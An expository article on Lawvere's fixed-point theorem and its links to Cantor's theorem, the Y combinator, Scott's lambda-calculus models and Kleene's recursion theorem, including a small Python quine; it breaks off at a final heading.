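# Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, the Y combinator and programs that refer to themselves

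## Lambda calculus, cartesian closed categories and Lawvere's theorem

F. William Lawvere published his fixed-point theorem, a result in category theory, in 1969. It gives a condition under which every map from an object Y to itself has a fixed point, a value y that the map sends to y. The proof takes a few lines, and much the same argument proves Cantor's theorem on infinite sets and yields the Y combinator, the standard device for recursion in the lambda calculus. With more care, the argument also leads to Kleene's theorem that a program can obtain its own source text.

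These subjects all concern how a definition can mention the thing it defines without being circular. For example, the usual definition of the factorial function sets fact(0) = 1 and fact(n) = n · fact(n − 1) for n > 0, so "fact" appears on both sides of the second equation. To remove the circularity, let F be the operation that turns any function g into the function whose value is 1 at 0 and n · g(n − 1) at every other n. The definition of F doesn't mention factorials. A factorial function is then any g with F(g) = g, which is called a fixed point of F. The remaining question is whether this equation has a solution. Some equations of this form have none; for example, no truth value equals its own negation. Lawvere found a setting in which every equation of this form has a solution.

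### Functions as terms

Alonzo Church introduced the lambda calculus in the 1930s as a notation for functions and their application. Three rules generate its terms. Every variable x is a term. If M and N are terms, so is MN, the application of M to N. If x is a variable and M is a term, so is λx.M, the function that returns M on input x. Application groups to the left, so MNP means (MN)P. The language itself has no numbers, though examples usually add some arithmetic.

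Computation consists of one rule, β-reduction:

(λx.M)N → M[N/x]

Here M[N/x] is M with N in place of every free x, that is, every x that no inner λ already binds. The lecture notes *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (2011) work an example in which a function takes another function as its input:

(λf.f(f y))(λx.x + 1)
→ (λx.x + 1)((λx.x + 1) y)
→ (λx.x + 1)(y + 1)
→ (y + 1) + 1

The first step replaces both occurrences of f with λx.x + 1, and each later step adds 1. Reducing the outer application before the inner one gives the same answer.

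Substitution can accidentally bind a free variable in the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of λx.λy.x(y − 5) applied to 2y. Simply replacing x with 2y gives λy.2y(y − 5), in which λy wrongly binds the y from the argument. Renaming the bound y to z first avoids this and gives λz.2y(z − 5).

Currying, named after the logician Haskell Curry, turns a function of two arguments into a function that takes the first argument and returns a function of the second. In the encyclopedia's example, λa.λb.√(a² + b²) computes the hypotenuse of a right triangle. Applying it to 3 gives λb.√(3² + b²), and applying that to 4 gives 5.

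An optional second rule, η, replaces λx.Mx by M. *What is a Model of the Linear Lambda Calculus?* (2026) states the rule with the condition that x must not occur free in M. Without this condition, η would wrongly replace λx.xx by x. The rule makes two functions equal when they always give the same results. If Mx = Nx for a fresh variable x, then λx.Mx = λx.Nx, so M = N by η. Without η, the calculus treats functions as rules, which may differ even when they always give the same results.

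The lambda calculus allows the term xx, in which a function is applied to itself. This is odd because if a function were a set of input–output pairs, x would have to contain a pair whose first member is x, which the axiom of foundation in set theory forbids. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early logical systems that Church and Curry built on top of the calculus turned out to be inconsistent, but the bare calculus is consistent even with self-application, meaning that reduction does not make all terms equal. For decades, it remained unclear what kind of mathematical object such terms could describe.

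### Products, function spaces and currying

Category theory provides a language for asking this. A category has objects and maps between them, each object has an identity map, and maps compose (g∘f means first f, then g). Sets and functions form the most familiar category. In other categories the objects carry some structure and the maps preserve it, so there are fewer maps.

A category is cartesian closed if it has three things:

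- **A one-point object 1.** Every object has exactly one map to 1. In sets, any set with a single element will do. A map 1 → A picks out one element of the set A, and in any category such a map counts as a *point* of A.
- **Products.** A × B comes with projections to A and to B, and any two maps X → A and X → B combine into a unique map X → A × B. In sets this is the set of ordered pairs. Combining the identity on A with itself gives the diagonal map A → A × A, which sends a to (a, a).
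- **Exponentials.** For objects A and Y there is an object Y^A, which plays the part of the maps from A to Y, with an evaluation map ev: Y^A × A → Y. In sets, ev(f, a) = f(a). For every map g: C × A → Y there must be exactly one map Λ(g): C → Y^A with ev(Λ(g)(c), a) = g(c, a).

The map Λ(g) is the curried form of g, and Λ corresponds to the λ sign. The defining equation for Λ(g) corresponds to β, since abstracting and then applying gives back the original value. The word "exactly" in the last clause gives η, since any map into Y^A that evaluates as g does must be Λ(g). Baez and Stay's *Physics, Topology, Logic and Computation* (2009) describes Joachim Lambek's theorem, which makes this correspondence precise. A typed lambda calculus, in which every term has a declared type of input and output, yields a cartesian closed category, and each such category yields a typed lambda calculus. Types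 rule out xx because x would have to be both an input and a function on such inputs, so the untyped calculus needs more than an ordinary cartesian closed category.

### Maps that name other maps

Every map f: A → Y has a *name*, the point of Y^A that corresponds to it under currying. A map φ: A → Y^A sends each point a of A to the name φ(a) of a map from A to Y, so the points of A label maps out of A itself. Lawvere's condition is that φ is *point-surjective*, meaning that for every point q of Y^A there is a point p of A with φ(p) = q. Every map from A to Y then has a label.

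Currying a function A × A → Y does not guarantee that every function from A to Y is labelled by an element of A. In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2026), Higuchi takes A = Y = {0, 1} and the exclusive-or function, whose value is 1 when its two inputs differ. Of the four functions from {0, 1} to itself, the curried exclusive-or labels only the identity and the swap, leaving the two constant functions without labels.

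Lawvere noticed that a weaker condition than point-surjectivity is enough. Call φ *weakly point-surjective* if for every map f: A → Y there is a point p of A such that φ(p)(a) = f(a) at every point a of A. The two conditions are equivalent for sets but can differ in other categories, because two different maps may agree at every point. Higuchi gives a small example of such maps. The objects are sets with a symmetry that swaps some elements, and maps must respect the symmetry. Let A have three elements, one fixed by the symmetry and two swapped. A point of A must be a fixed element, so A has only one point, and maps that differ only on the swapped elements agree at every point.

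A condition stronger than both is that φ has a companion map s: Y^A → A with φ∘s equal to the identity. Then s assigns a label to each map, so φ is point-surjective. The thesis *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) sets out this ordering of the conditions.

### The theorem and its proof

**Theorem.** In a cartesian closed category, if some object A has a weakly point-surjective map φ: A → Y^A, then every map t: Y → Y has a fixed point.

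This is Theorem 1.1 of Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (2006), a reprint of the 1969 paper with a new commentary. The proof below uses the same notation as the page *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* on nLab, a collaborative wiki for category theory.

1. Take any t: Y → Y and define q(a) = t(φ(a)(a)). This is a genuine map A → Y in the category, since it is a composite of maps: copy a with the diagonal, apply φ to one copy, evaluate the result at the other, then apply t.
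2. By hypothesis some point p of A names q, so φ(p)(a) = q(a) for every point a.
3. Put a = p. Then φ(p)(p) = q(p).
4. By the definition of q, q(p) = t(φ(p)(p)).
5. Hence φ(p)(p) = t(φ(p)(p)), and y = φ(p)(p) is a fixed point of t.

The self-reference happens in step 3, where p is both the label of the map q and the input to q. The construction is not circular, because we define q from what was already given and only then use the hypothesis to get its label.

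The hypothesis is also stronger than necessary, since it provides a label for every map A → Y and the proof uses only the label of one map, q. Yanofsky points this out in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003) and relies on it in applications, where it is often easy to label q but may be impossible to label every map.

Lawvere's theorem becomes false if φ is only required to be an epimorphism, the usual categorical stand-in for a surjective map. A map φ is an epimorphism if g∘φ = h∘φ always forces g = h. nLab gives a counterexample in a suitable category of topological spaces and continuous maps. Let S be the circle, so that points of S^ℕ are infinite sequences of points on the circle. Some countable set of these sequences comes arbitrarily close to all the others, so there is a map φ: ℕ → S^ℕ with dense image. In this category that makes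 φ an epimorphism, because a continuous map is determined by its values on a dense set. Yet a quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point. The proof breaks at step 2, which needs an exact label for the sequence q, where q(n) is a quarter turn away from φ(n)(n). Some labelled sequences are close to q, but closeness constrains only finitely many positions at a time, and the sequence with label p always differs from q at position p.

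### Cantor's theorem

The contrapositive of the theorem is that if some t: Y → Y has no fixed point, then no object A has a weakly point-surjective map to Y^A. Let Y = {true, false} and let t be negation, which has no fixed point. Each function from a set A to {true, false} corresponds to a subset of A, the elements it maps to true. So no function from A to the set of its subsets reaches every subset, which is Cantor's theorem.

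A three-element set shows the mechanism. Let A = {0, 1, 2}, and let row p of the table list the values of φ(p).

| | at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(0) | **true** | false | true | {0, 2} |
| φ(1) | false | **false** | true | {2} |
| φ(2) | true | true | **true** | {0, 1, 2} |
| q | false | true | false | {1} |

The bold entries are the values φ(a)(a), and q negates each of them, so q differs from row 0 at position 0, from row 1 at position 1 and from row 2 at position 2. Counting also shows that a subset is missing, since three rows cannot cover eight subsets, but the diagonal argument produces a particular missing subset and works just as well when A is infinite. Adding {1} as a new row with label 3 does not complete the table. The table also gains a column, and since 3 is not a member of {1}, the diagonal argument now produces {1, 3}, which is missing from the new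 table.

Cantor's argument had this form. In the translation that Yanofsky reprints, Cantor supposes that a two-variable function φ(x, z) runs through all the two-valued functions of x as z varies, then takes a function g(x) that differs from φ(x, x) for every x. Lawvere originally aimed to show that Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth follow from the same simple algebra.

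### How little the proof uses

The theorem is stated using exponentials, but its proof hardly uses them. One can undo the currying and replace φ: A → Y^A by a map g: A × A → Y, a two-way table like the one above. The hypothesis is then that for every f: A → Y there is a point p with g(p, a) = f(a) at every point a. Lawvere stated this version for any category with finite products. He first deduced it from the cartesian closed case by an embedding, then called that proof "somewhat ridiculous", since the direct one is just as short. This version covers Russell's paradox, with set membership as the table, without assuming that the universe of sets has a function space. Abramsky and Zvesper add in a footnote to *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) that the argument requires even less than products.

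Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, worked out how much more. The proof never uses the projections from A × A back to A. It never regroups (A × B) × C as A × (B × C), and the one-point object could be any fixed object. Roberts keeps three ingredients: an operation # that combines two objects (and two maps) into one, a chosen object K whose maps K → A play the part of points, and for each object X a copying map δ: X → X # X that commutes with every map. Suppose F: A # A → Y and t: Y → Y are maps, and some p: K → A satisfies

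F∘(p # a)∘δ = t∘F∘δ∘a for every a: K → A.

Then y = F∘δ∘p is a fixed point of t. When a = p, the left side becomes F∘δ∘p, which is y, because copying and then applying p to both copies is the same as applying p and then copying. The right side is t∘y.

Roberts gives an example where the extra generality is useful. It consists of countably infinite sets with only those functions that send finitely many inputs to any one output. This rules out the projections from A × A, which send infinitely many pairs to each output, so Lawvere's version does not apply directly. The diagonal argument still works, because for any allowed table F: A × A → ℕ, the function F(a, a) + 1 is also allowed and matches no row.

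Copying, however, cannot be dropped. Logicians distinguish rules for discarding a premise, reordering premises and using one premise twice, and Roberts's axioms correspond to a logic with only the last of these. Lambda terms can likewise produce fixed points by duplicating inputs, without discarding or reordering them. Let B compose functions, with Bxyz = x(yz), and let W duplicate an input, with Wxy = xyy. Roberts reports that Richard Statman found a term built only from B and W, B(WW)(BW(BBB)), that produces a fixed point of any x. Applied to x, it reduces to VVV, where V = W(B(Bx)), and unfolding the first V gives VVV = x(VVV).

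### Refuting labellings and producing fixed points

The theorem implies that no labelling map φ exists if some t has no fixed point, as in Cantor's theorem. When φ does exist, every t has a fixed point, and the proof shows how to build one from the label of q.

For plain sets, Lawvere's theorem produces only trivial fixed points. If a set Y has two or more elements, the function that sends one element b to some other element and everything else to b has no fixed point. As Higuchi notes, a labelling of all functions A → Y therefore exists only when A is non-empty and Y has exactly one element, which every function from Y to itself must fix.

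Working in a category with fewer maps avoids this obstacle. If the truth values are ordered with false below true, and only functions that preserve the order are allowed, negation is excluded. The three remaining functions, the identity and the two constants, each have a fixed point. This removes the obstacle, but a labelling still has to be constructed separately. In 1969 Lawvere left one such case open, inviting experts on recursive functions (the functions that programs compute) to consider whether the theorem had applications there. The untyped lambda calculus is an even more direct case. Any of its terms can be applied to any other, so a model of it requires an object whose points label all the maps from that object to itself. This is Lawvere's hypothesis with A and Y the same.

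## Reflexive objects: the Y combinator and Scott's models

A reflexive object is an object U of a cartesian closed category with two maps, app: U → U^U and lam: U^U → U, such that app∘lam is the identity. The map app turns an element of U into a function on U, and lam turns a function on U into an element of U. These maps give every untyped lambda term a meaning in U. The term MN means app(M)(N). A term M with a free variable x describes a function x ↦ M from U to U, and λx.M means lam(x ↦ M).

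The equation app∘lam = id is the β rule. To form λx.M, lam turns the function x ↦ M into an element of U. To apply that element to N, app recovers the function, whose value at N is M[N/x]. According to nLab's *reflexive object*, the η rule corresponds to the reverse equation, lam∘app = id, which the definition does not require. Without it, different elements of U may act as the same function, and lam returns only one of them.

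A reflexive object satisfies Lawvere's hypothesis automatically: app is point-surjective because lam(q) names each point q of U^U.

### Deriving Y and running it

Lawvere's proof now works with U in place of both objects and app in place of φ. Let f be an element of U and t the map y ↦ fy.

1. The diagonal map sends x to t(app(x)(x)), which is f(xx) in lambda notation.
2. Its name is p = λx.f(xx).
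3. The fixed point is p applied to itself, pp = (λx.f(xx))(λx.f(xx)).
4. One β step confirms this, since (λx.f(xx))p → f(pp).

Abstracting over f gives the Y combinator:

Y = λf.(λx.f(xx))(λx.f(xx))

For the factorial, let F = λg.λn.(if n = 0 then 1 else n · g(n − 1)). The function YF then satisfies YF = F(YF), and nLab's *fixed-point combinator* unrolls it at 3:

(YF) 3 = F(YF) 3
= 3 · (YF) 2
= 3 · 2 · (YF) 1
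= 3 · 2 · 1 · (YF) 0
= 3 · 2 · 1 · 1 = 6

Each use of YF = F(YF) produces one more copy of the body of F, and the test n = 0 eventually discards the remaining copy. Strict languages evaluate an argument before calling a function, so they would expand YF forever without testing n. They need the delayed variant λf.(λx.f(λv.xxv))(λx.f(λv.xxv)), which expands only when applied to a number.

The steps above are equalities, but not all of them are reductions. Both YF and F(YF) reduce to F(pp), where p = λx.F(xx), but YF does not in general reduce to F(YF). With Alan Turing's combinator Θ = (λx.λy.y(xxy))(λx.λy.y(xxy)), ΘF does reduce to F(ΘF).

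### One term for every function

By Lawvere's theorem, each map t has a fixed point, but this does not imply that a single map in the category takes every t to a fixed point of t. For example, every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. But some continuous families of these functions have no fixed point that varies continuously with the function, because the fixed point on one side disappears partway through and the only one left is some distance away.

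The thesis *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* closes this gap by carrying a parameter b, taken from any object B, through the whole argument. The hypothesis becomes that for every map f: B × A → Y there is a map n: B → A with

φ(n(b))(a) = f(b, a),

where a may itself depend on b. The conclusion is that every t: B × Y → Y has a map t†: B → Y with t†(b) = t(b, t†(b)). The proof is the old one with b added. Let n(b) name the map a ↦ t(b, φ(a)(a)), and set t†(b) = φ(n(b))(n(b)). When B is the one-point object, this is Lawvere's theorem again.

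The thesis also proves that, in a cartesian closed category, having t† for every B and t is equivalent to having a single map fix: Y^Y → Y with fix(f) = f(fix(f)). To get fix, take B = Y^Y and let t be evaluation, so that t†(f) = f(t†(f)).

Reflexive objects also satisfy the parametric hypothesis. Currying f: B × U → U gives a map B → U^U, and composing that map with lam gives the required names. *How to derive the Y combinator* (2024) points out that because lam is an explicit function, there is no need to choose a name for each map separately. For B = U and t(f, y) = fy, the map t† sends f to (λx.f(xx))(λx.f(xx)), and lam turns t† into the element of U that is the meaning of Y.

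### Why sets are not enough

All of this assumes that a nontrivial reflexive object exists, but there is none among sets. Every set with two or more elements has a function to itself without a fixed point, so the only reflexive object is the one-element set, which makes all lambda terms equal.

Self-application causes no difficulty by itself. The logician Dana Scott (1980), in *Lambda Calculus*, gives a toy example in which each real number acts on real numbers by addition, so that x(y) = x + y. Then x(x) = 2x makes sense. But no number a satisfies a(x) = 2x for every x, so no number represents doubling. Nor can one enlarge the model until every definable function is represented, because the function x ↦ 1 + x is already represented and has no fixed point.

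Scott at first criticised the untyped calculus for having no clear mathematical foundation. Christopher Strachey, his collaborator on the theory of programming languages, used it as freely as school algebra. In 1969 Scott circulated a paper offering a typed system instead, which he published in 1993 as *A type-theoretical alternative to ISWIM, CUCH, OWHY*. Also in 1969, he found a model of the untyped calculus by keeping only the continuous functions.

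### The model Pω

The easiest model to describe is Pω, whose elements are the sets of natural numbers, ordered by inclusion. Gordon Plotkin found essentially this model in 1972. Scott rediscovered it and developed it in detail in *Data Types as Lattices* (1976), where he noted that recursion theorists had been using its application operation since the 1950s without connecting it to the lambda calculus.

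A function f on Pω is continuous if f(x) is always the union of the sets f(e) for finite e ⊆ x. This means that whenever a number m belongs to f(x), finitely many elements of x are enough to put it there, and adding more elements to x never removes it. The complement function is not continuous, because adding 5 to x removes 5 from the complement. It has no fixed point, since no set equals its own complement, but this doesn't contradict the fact that every continuous function on Pω has one.

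The values of a continuous function on finite sets determine the whole function, so a single set of numbers can record it. This takes two codings. Let e_n be the finite set of exponents in the binary expansion of n. For example, 5 = 2⁰ + 2² gives e_5 = {0, 2}, and e_0 is empty. Then code each pair of numbers as a single number:

(n, m) = ½(n + m)(n + m + 1) + m

The two maps are

lam(f) = {(n, m) : m ∈ f(e_n)}
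app(u)(x) = {m : (n, m) ∈ u for some e_n ⊆ x}.

The number (n, m) acts as the instruction "if the input contains e_n, put m in the output". The equation app(lam(f)) = f holds because m belongs to app(lam(f))(x) exactly when m ∈ f(e_n) for some e_n ⊆ x, and by continuity this happens exactly when m ∈ f(x).

There are as many continuous functions on Pω as there are sets of numbers. Scott observes that there are strictly more functions that preserve inclusion, so requiring functions only to preserve inclusion would not have been a strong enough restriction.

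As an example, take f(x) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ x}. The first few finite sets contribute these numbers to its code:

| n | e_n | f(e_n) | numbers in lam(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | {0} | (0, 0) = 0 |
| 1 | {0} | {0, 2} | (1, 0) = 1, (1, 2) = 8 |
| 2 | {1} | {0, 3} | (2, 0) = 3, (2, 3) = 18 |
| 3 | {0, 1} | {0, 2, 3} | (3, 0) = 6, (3, 2) = 17, (3, 3) = 24 |

Let u be the whole code, which begins 0, 1, 3, 6, 8, 10. Applying u to itself takes only ordinary arithmetic and gives f(u), which begins 0, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12. The first u in uu serves as a list of instructions and the second as a set of numbers. The only sets in u's pairs are finite, and u is infinite, so a function can be applied to itself without being a member of one of its own pairs.

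The η rule fails in Pω because not every set is the full code of a function. The set {0} contains only the instruction (0, 0), which puts 0 in every output, so {0} represents the constant function with value {0}. But lam gives this function the code {(n, 0) : n ≥ 0} = {0, 1, 3, 6, 10, …}, which contains an instruction to output 0 for every finite input. In general, u is a subset of lam(app(u)) but need not equal it. Scott did not consider this a defect, since η amounts to assuming that every object is a function.

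### The model D∞

Scott's first model, D∞, does satisfy η. Its construction starts from an algebraic lattice D_0, which is a kind of ordered set, and repeatedly forms the set of continuous functions, D_{n+1} = [D_n → D_n]. If D_0 has two elements, with ⊥ below ⊤, then D_1 has three and D_2 has ten.

Each level embeds in the next. An element d of D_0 becomes the constant function with value d, and a function g in D_1 projects back down to g(⊥). At higher levels, a function g becomes the function that projects its input down one level, applies g, and embeds the result. An element of D∞ is a sequence (d_0, d_1, d_2, …) in which each term is the projection of the next one. The result of applying d to e is the limit of d_{n+1}(e_n) as n increases. Every continuous function on D∞ arises from exactly one such sequence, so D∞ is isomorphic to its own function space, and app and lam are inverse to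 each other.

There are many such objects. Scott's *Continuous Lattices* proves that every topological space whose open sets can distinguish its points embeds in a lattice that is isomorphic to its own function space. In 1980 Scott also constructed a model in which η holds from a close relative of Pω. The first stage of the construction replaces each set by the full code of the function it represents. The next stage applies the same replacement to that function's inputs and outputs, and so on. The model consists of the sets that every stage leaves unchanged.

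### Which fixed point does Y find?

Continuity gives a second way to find fixed points, without self-application. Starting from the empty set and repeatedly applying the function f in the table gives ∅, {0}, {0, 2}, {0, 2, 4} and so on. The union of these sets is the set of even numbers, which f leaves unchanged.

The same method works for every continuous f on Pω. Since ∅ ⊆ f(∅) and f preserves inclusion, the sets ∅, f(∅), f(f(∅)), … form an increasing chain. Let z be its union. By continuity, f(z) is the union of f(∅), f(f(∅)), …, which is also z, so f(z) = z. If x is any other fixed point, then ∅ ⊆ x, hence f(∅) ⊆ f(x) = x, and repeating the argument gives z ⊆ x. So z is the least fixed point. For example, the function x ↦ x ∪ {0} fixes every set that contains 0, and iteration from ∅ gives the least of these, {0}.

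Lawvere's proof shows only that Yf is some fixed point of f, but in Pω it is the least one. Scott proved this by adapting an argument David Park had devised for the earlier kind of model. Let a be any fixed point of f and let d = λx.f(xx), so that Yf = dd. By continuity, dd ⊆ a follows if e_k e_k ⊆ a for every finite e_k ⊆ d.

1. Use induction on k, and suppose that m ∈ e_k e_k.
2. By the definition of app, some n satisfies (n, m) ∈ e_k and e_n ⊆ e_k.
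3. The codings ensure that n ≤ (n, m) < k, so e_n e_n ⊆ a by the induction hypothesis.
4. Since (n, m) ∈ d, the number m belongs to f(e_n e_n), which is a subset of f(a) = a.

Step 3 depends on how pairs are coded, and the result can fail under other codings. Applying Y to the identity gives (λx.xx)(λx.xx), which denotes the empty set under the standard coding. Scott reports a 1978 theorem of Baeten and Boerboom that one can recode the pairs to make this term denote any chosen set. Park likewise found a non-standard version of D∞ in which Y does not give least fixed points. The equations of the lambda calculus hold in all these models, so they do not determine which fixed point Y gives.

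A version of the result holds for the terms themselves, without any model. Helfer (2025), in *Y is a least fixed point combinator*, orders closed terms by setting G ≤ H if, whenever GN reduces to a term that cannot reduce further, HN reduces to the same term. In this order, YF ≤ M for every fixed point M of F. The idea of the proof is that a terminating computation with YF depends only on YF being a fixed point of F. Replacing YF by a new symbol y with the rule y → Fy therefore gives the same answer, and so does replacing y by M. Helfer shows that Turing's Θ has the same property and conjectures that every fixed-point combinator does.

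### What happens to negation

Negation has no fixed point among the two truth values, yet Y applied to "not" must satisfy Y not = not(Y not). Evaluating this expression never terminates, because each step puts another "not" in front without producing a truth value.

In Pω, let {1} stand for true and {0} for false. Define not(x) to contain 0 when 1 ∈ x, and 1 when 0 ∈ x. This function is continuous and swaps the two truth values. Its fixed points are the empty set, which Scott reads as "undefined", and {0, 1}, a value that is both true and false. Y gives the smaller fixed point, so Y not denotes the empty set.

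Written out, Y not is (λx.not(xx))(λx.not(xx)), which is Russell's paradox in lambda notation. According to Scott, Church's original idea in 1932 was that such a term lacks a truth value. Kleene and Rosser showed in 1935 that Church's full logical system was inconsistent, but the idea works for the bare calculus. A contradiction would require the further assumption that every term is either true or false, which neither the calculus nor the model includes.

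### Every lambda theory has a reflexive object

Pω and D∞ satisfy different equations, so they have different lambda theories. A lambda theory is a set of equations between terms that includes β and respects application and abstraction. Scott showed in *Relating Theories of the λ-Calculus* (1980) that every lambda theory consists of the equations that hold in some reflexive object in a cartesian closed category.

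The construction, described on nLab, builds the category from the theory's terms. Here f∘g means λx.f(gx). An object is a closed term A with A∘A = A. One can think of A as a function that converts any input to a certain type and leaves inputs already of that type unchanged. A map from A to B is a closed term f with B∘f∘A = f, and the exponential B^A is the term λf.B∘f∘A.

Let U be the identity term λx.x. Then U^U is the term λf.λx.fx, which serves as both app and lam. Composing this term with itself gives the identity on U^U, as the definition of a reflexive object requires. The term equals the identity on U exactly when the theory includes η. *Classical lambda calculus in modern dress* (2012) restates the theorem so that the theory's terms with n free variables correspond exactly to the maps from Uⁿ to U.

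The construction only rearranges a theory's terms, so it cannot show that the theory is consistent. If a theory equates all terms, its U has a single point. Pω does show that β is consistent, because it is built from sets of numbers and gives λx.λy.x and λx.λy.y different meanings.

*What is a Model of the Linear Lambda Calculus?* extends Scott's theorem to the linear lambda calculus, in which every variable occurs exactly once. The models of this calculus are also reflexive objects, but in categories that need not have a copying map. The term λx.f(xx) is not linear because it uses x twice, so the derivation of Y fails at its first step in this calculus.

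## Kleene's recursion theorem: how a program obtains its own source code

In a reflexive object, an element can be both a function and an input. Programs also have this double role, because one program's text can be another program's input. Stephen Kleene used this fact in 1938 to prove his second recursion theorem, which shows that a program can obtain its own text and compute with it. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) calls the result the "Fundamental Theorem of Computation" and notes that, despite its usual name, recursion is not essential to it.

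### Programs as data

Every program in a fixed programming language has a number, called its code, which can be the program's text read as one long number. φ_p denotes the function that program p computes. This function may be undefined at some inputs, because p may run forever on them. An equation between two such values means that either both exist and are equal, or neither exists.

Two operations on codes matter here:

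- **Running a program.** There is a universal program U with φ_U(x, y) = φ_x(y). It is an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself.
- **Writing an input into a program.** There is a computable function S with φ_{S(p, x)}(y) = φ_p(x, y). If p adds two numbers, then S(p, 3) is a program that adds 3 to one number. Kleene's s-m-n theorem provides S.

S is the counterpart of currying for program texts. It edits p without running it, so it returns an answer even if p would run forever.

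The choice of language hardly matters. Kavvos's thesis *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* cites Hartley Rogers's theorem that a computable one-to-one correspondence translates between any two numberings that cover all computable functions and have both operations.

### The theorem and its proof

**Theorem.** For every computable f(c, x) there is a program e with φ_e(x) = f(e, x) for every x.

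One can read f as a specification of what a program with code c should do on input x. The theorem provides a program that meets this specification when c is its own code.

1. The function that sends (y, x) to f(S(y, y), x) is computable, so some program p computes it.
2. Let e = S(p, p).
3. By the defining property of S, φ_e(x) = φ_p(p, x).
4. By the choice of p, φ_p(p, x) = f(S(p, p), x) = f(e, x).

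This is the derivation of the Y combinator with S(y, y) in the place of xx:

| | Lambda calculus | Program codes |
|---|---|---|
| self-application | xx | S(y, y) |
| what p does | sends x to f(xx) | sends (y, x) to f(S(y, y), x) |
| fixed point | pp | e = S(p, p) |
| result | pp = f(pp) | φ_e(x) = f(e, x) |

The important difference, shown in the last row, is that f receives the function pp in the lambda calculus, while in Kleene's theorem it receives the number e, from which it can recover the program's text.

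A program can construct e from a program for f, since this takes only text editing. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) bases source-code translators on this proof. It also reduces the case of several programs that need one another's codes to that of a single program. For two programs with specifications f₁ and f₂, Kleene's theorem gives an e with φ_e(i, x) = f_i(S(e, 1), S(e, 2), x). The programs S(e, 1) and S(e, 2) can then each use both codes.

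### A program that prints itself

If f(c, x) = c, the theorem gives a program that outputs its own code, known as a quine. Here is one in Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

In a Python template, %r marks a gap for a quoted copy of a value, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The expression s%s fills the gap in s with a quoted copy of s itself. The parts correspond to the proof as follows:

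| In the proof | In the quine |
|---|---|
| the template p | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` |
| the self-application S(y, y) | `s%s` |
| the program e = S(p, p) | the whole line |
| the use that f makes of the code | `print` |

A program can't contain a literal copy of itself plus anything else, since it would have to be longer than itself. The template therefore has a gap where the copy belongs. When the program runs, `s%s` fills the gap and produces the full 31-character line without opening the program's file.

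A small change gives a program that reports its own length:

```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

It prints 41, the number of characters in the line. Any other computable function can replace `len`. According to Kavvos's thesis, Leonard Adleman used Kleene's theorem in 1990 to construct a program that met his mathematical definition of a computer virus.

### Rogers's form

Textbooks often give the theorem in a version that Rogers popularised: for every computable function f that sends each code to a code, there is an e with

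φ_e = φ_{f(e)}.

The programs e and f(e) usually have different texts, but they compute the same function. For example, taking f(x) = x + 1 shows that any such numbering has two consecutive codes whose programs compute the same function.

Applying Kleene's theorem to φ_U(f(c), x), which runs the program f(c) on x, gives Rogers's form. For the converse, if q computes f(c, x), then applying Rogers's form to the function c ↦ S(q, c) gives an e with φ_e(x) = φ_{S(q, e)}(x) = f(e, x).

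One version of the theorem can hold without the other in numberings that lack a computable U or S. Kavvos's thesis mentions a 1980 result of Riccardi that some numberings have fixed points of Rogers's kind but not of Kleene's.

### Calling itself and reading itself

Kleene's theorem can do the work of Y. For the factorial, Kavvos's thesis takes

f(c, x) = 1 if x = 0, and x · φ_U(c, x − 1) otherwise.

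The resulting program e satisfies φ_e(x) = x · φ_e(x − 1) for x > 0, so it computes the factorial. It runs slowly as written because each recursive call starts another interpreter, so computing φ_e(3) takes three nested interpreters. Neil Jones, a computer scientist known for his work on automatic program specialisation, asked how to avoid these layers.

The factorial specification only runs c, so any other program for the same function would serve equally well. Such uses of code are *extensional*. In Rogers's form, f is extensional if φ_a = φ_b always implies φ_{f(a)} = φ_{f(b)}. An *intensional* operation may also depend on the text. The thesis gives an example:

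f(x) = x + 1 if x is even, and x − 1 if x is odd.

This f swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. Neighbouring codes usually belong to unrelated programs, so f can send two programs for the same function to programs for different functions. Rogers's form still applies, and it implies that for some k the programs 2k and 2k + 1 compute the same function. That function depends on how the programs are numbered.

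Access to the text matters when a program has to deal with another program that may inspect it. Sifnaios (2026), in *The gate of self-address*, considers any program a that tries to recognise the programs that do not output 1 on input 0. Kleene's theorem gives a program δ that runs a on δ's own code:

- If a answers that δ does not output 1, then δ outputs 1, so a is wrong.
- If a gives any other answer, then δ outputs 0, so a has missed it.
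- If a runs forever, so does δ, and a never recognises it.

The construction makes no assumption about how a decides. It works even if a looks only at whether the code is even.

### Quoted terms in the lambda calculus

A lambda term cannot do this with an ordinary argument. Let ⌜M⌝ be the numeral for the code of the term M, and suppose some term Q satisfied QM = ⌜M⌝ for every M. Let I = λx.x. Since II reduces to I,

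⌜I⌝ = QI = Q(II) = ⌜II⌝.

But I and II are different terms with different codes, and the lambda calculus never equates two different numerals, so Q cannot exist. Kavvos's thesis attributes this argument to Henk Barendregt. It also explains that if one adds quotation to the language anyway, two terms are interchangeable in every program only if they are the same up to renaming bound variables, a theorem Wand published in 1998. Even replacing II by I could then change a program's result.

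Terms can still compute with codes that they receive as codes. There are terms app, gnum and E with

app⌜M⌝⌜N⌝ = ⌜MN⌝, gnum⌜M⌝ = ⌜⌜M⌝⌝ and E⌜M⌝ = M.

The first joins two quoted terms, the second quotes a quotation, and the third is an interpreter. With the first two, one can prove a version of Kleene's theorem for lambda terms: for every F there is an X with X = F⌜X⌝. Let W = λx.F(app x (gnum x)) and X = W⌜W⌝. Then

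X = W⌜W⌝
= F(app⌜W⌝(gnum⌜W⌝))
= F(app⌜W⌝⌜⌜W⌝⌝)
= F⌜W⌜W⌝⌝
= F⌜X⌝.

The ordinary fixed points follow by using E. Given a term f, take F = λx.f(Ex). Then X = f(E⌜X⌝) = fX.

### Kleene's first recursion theorem

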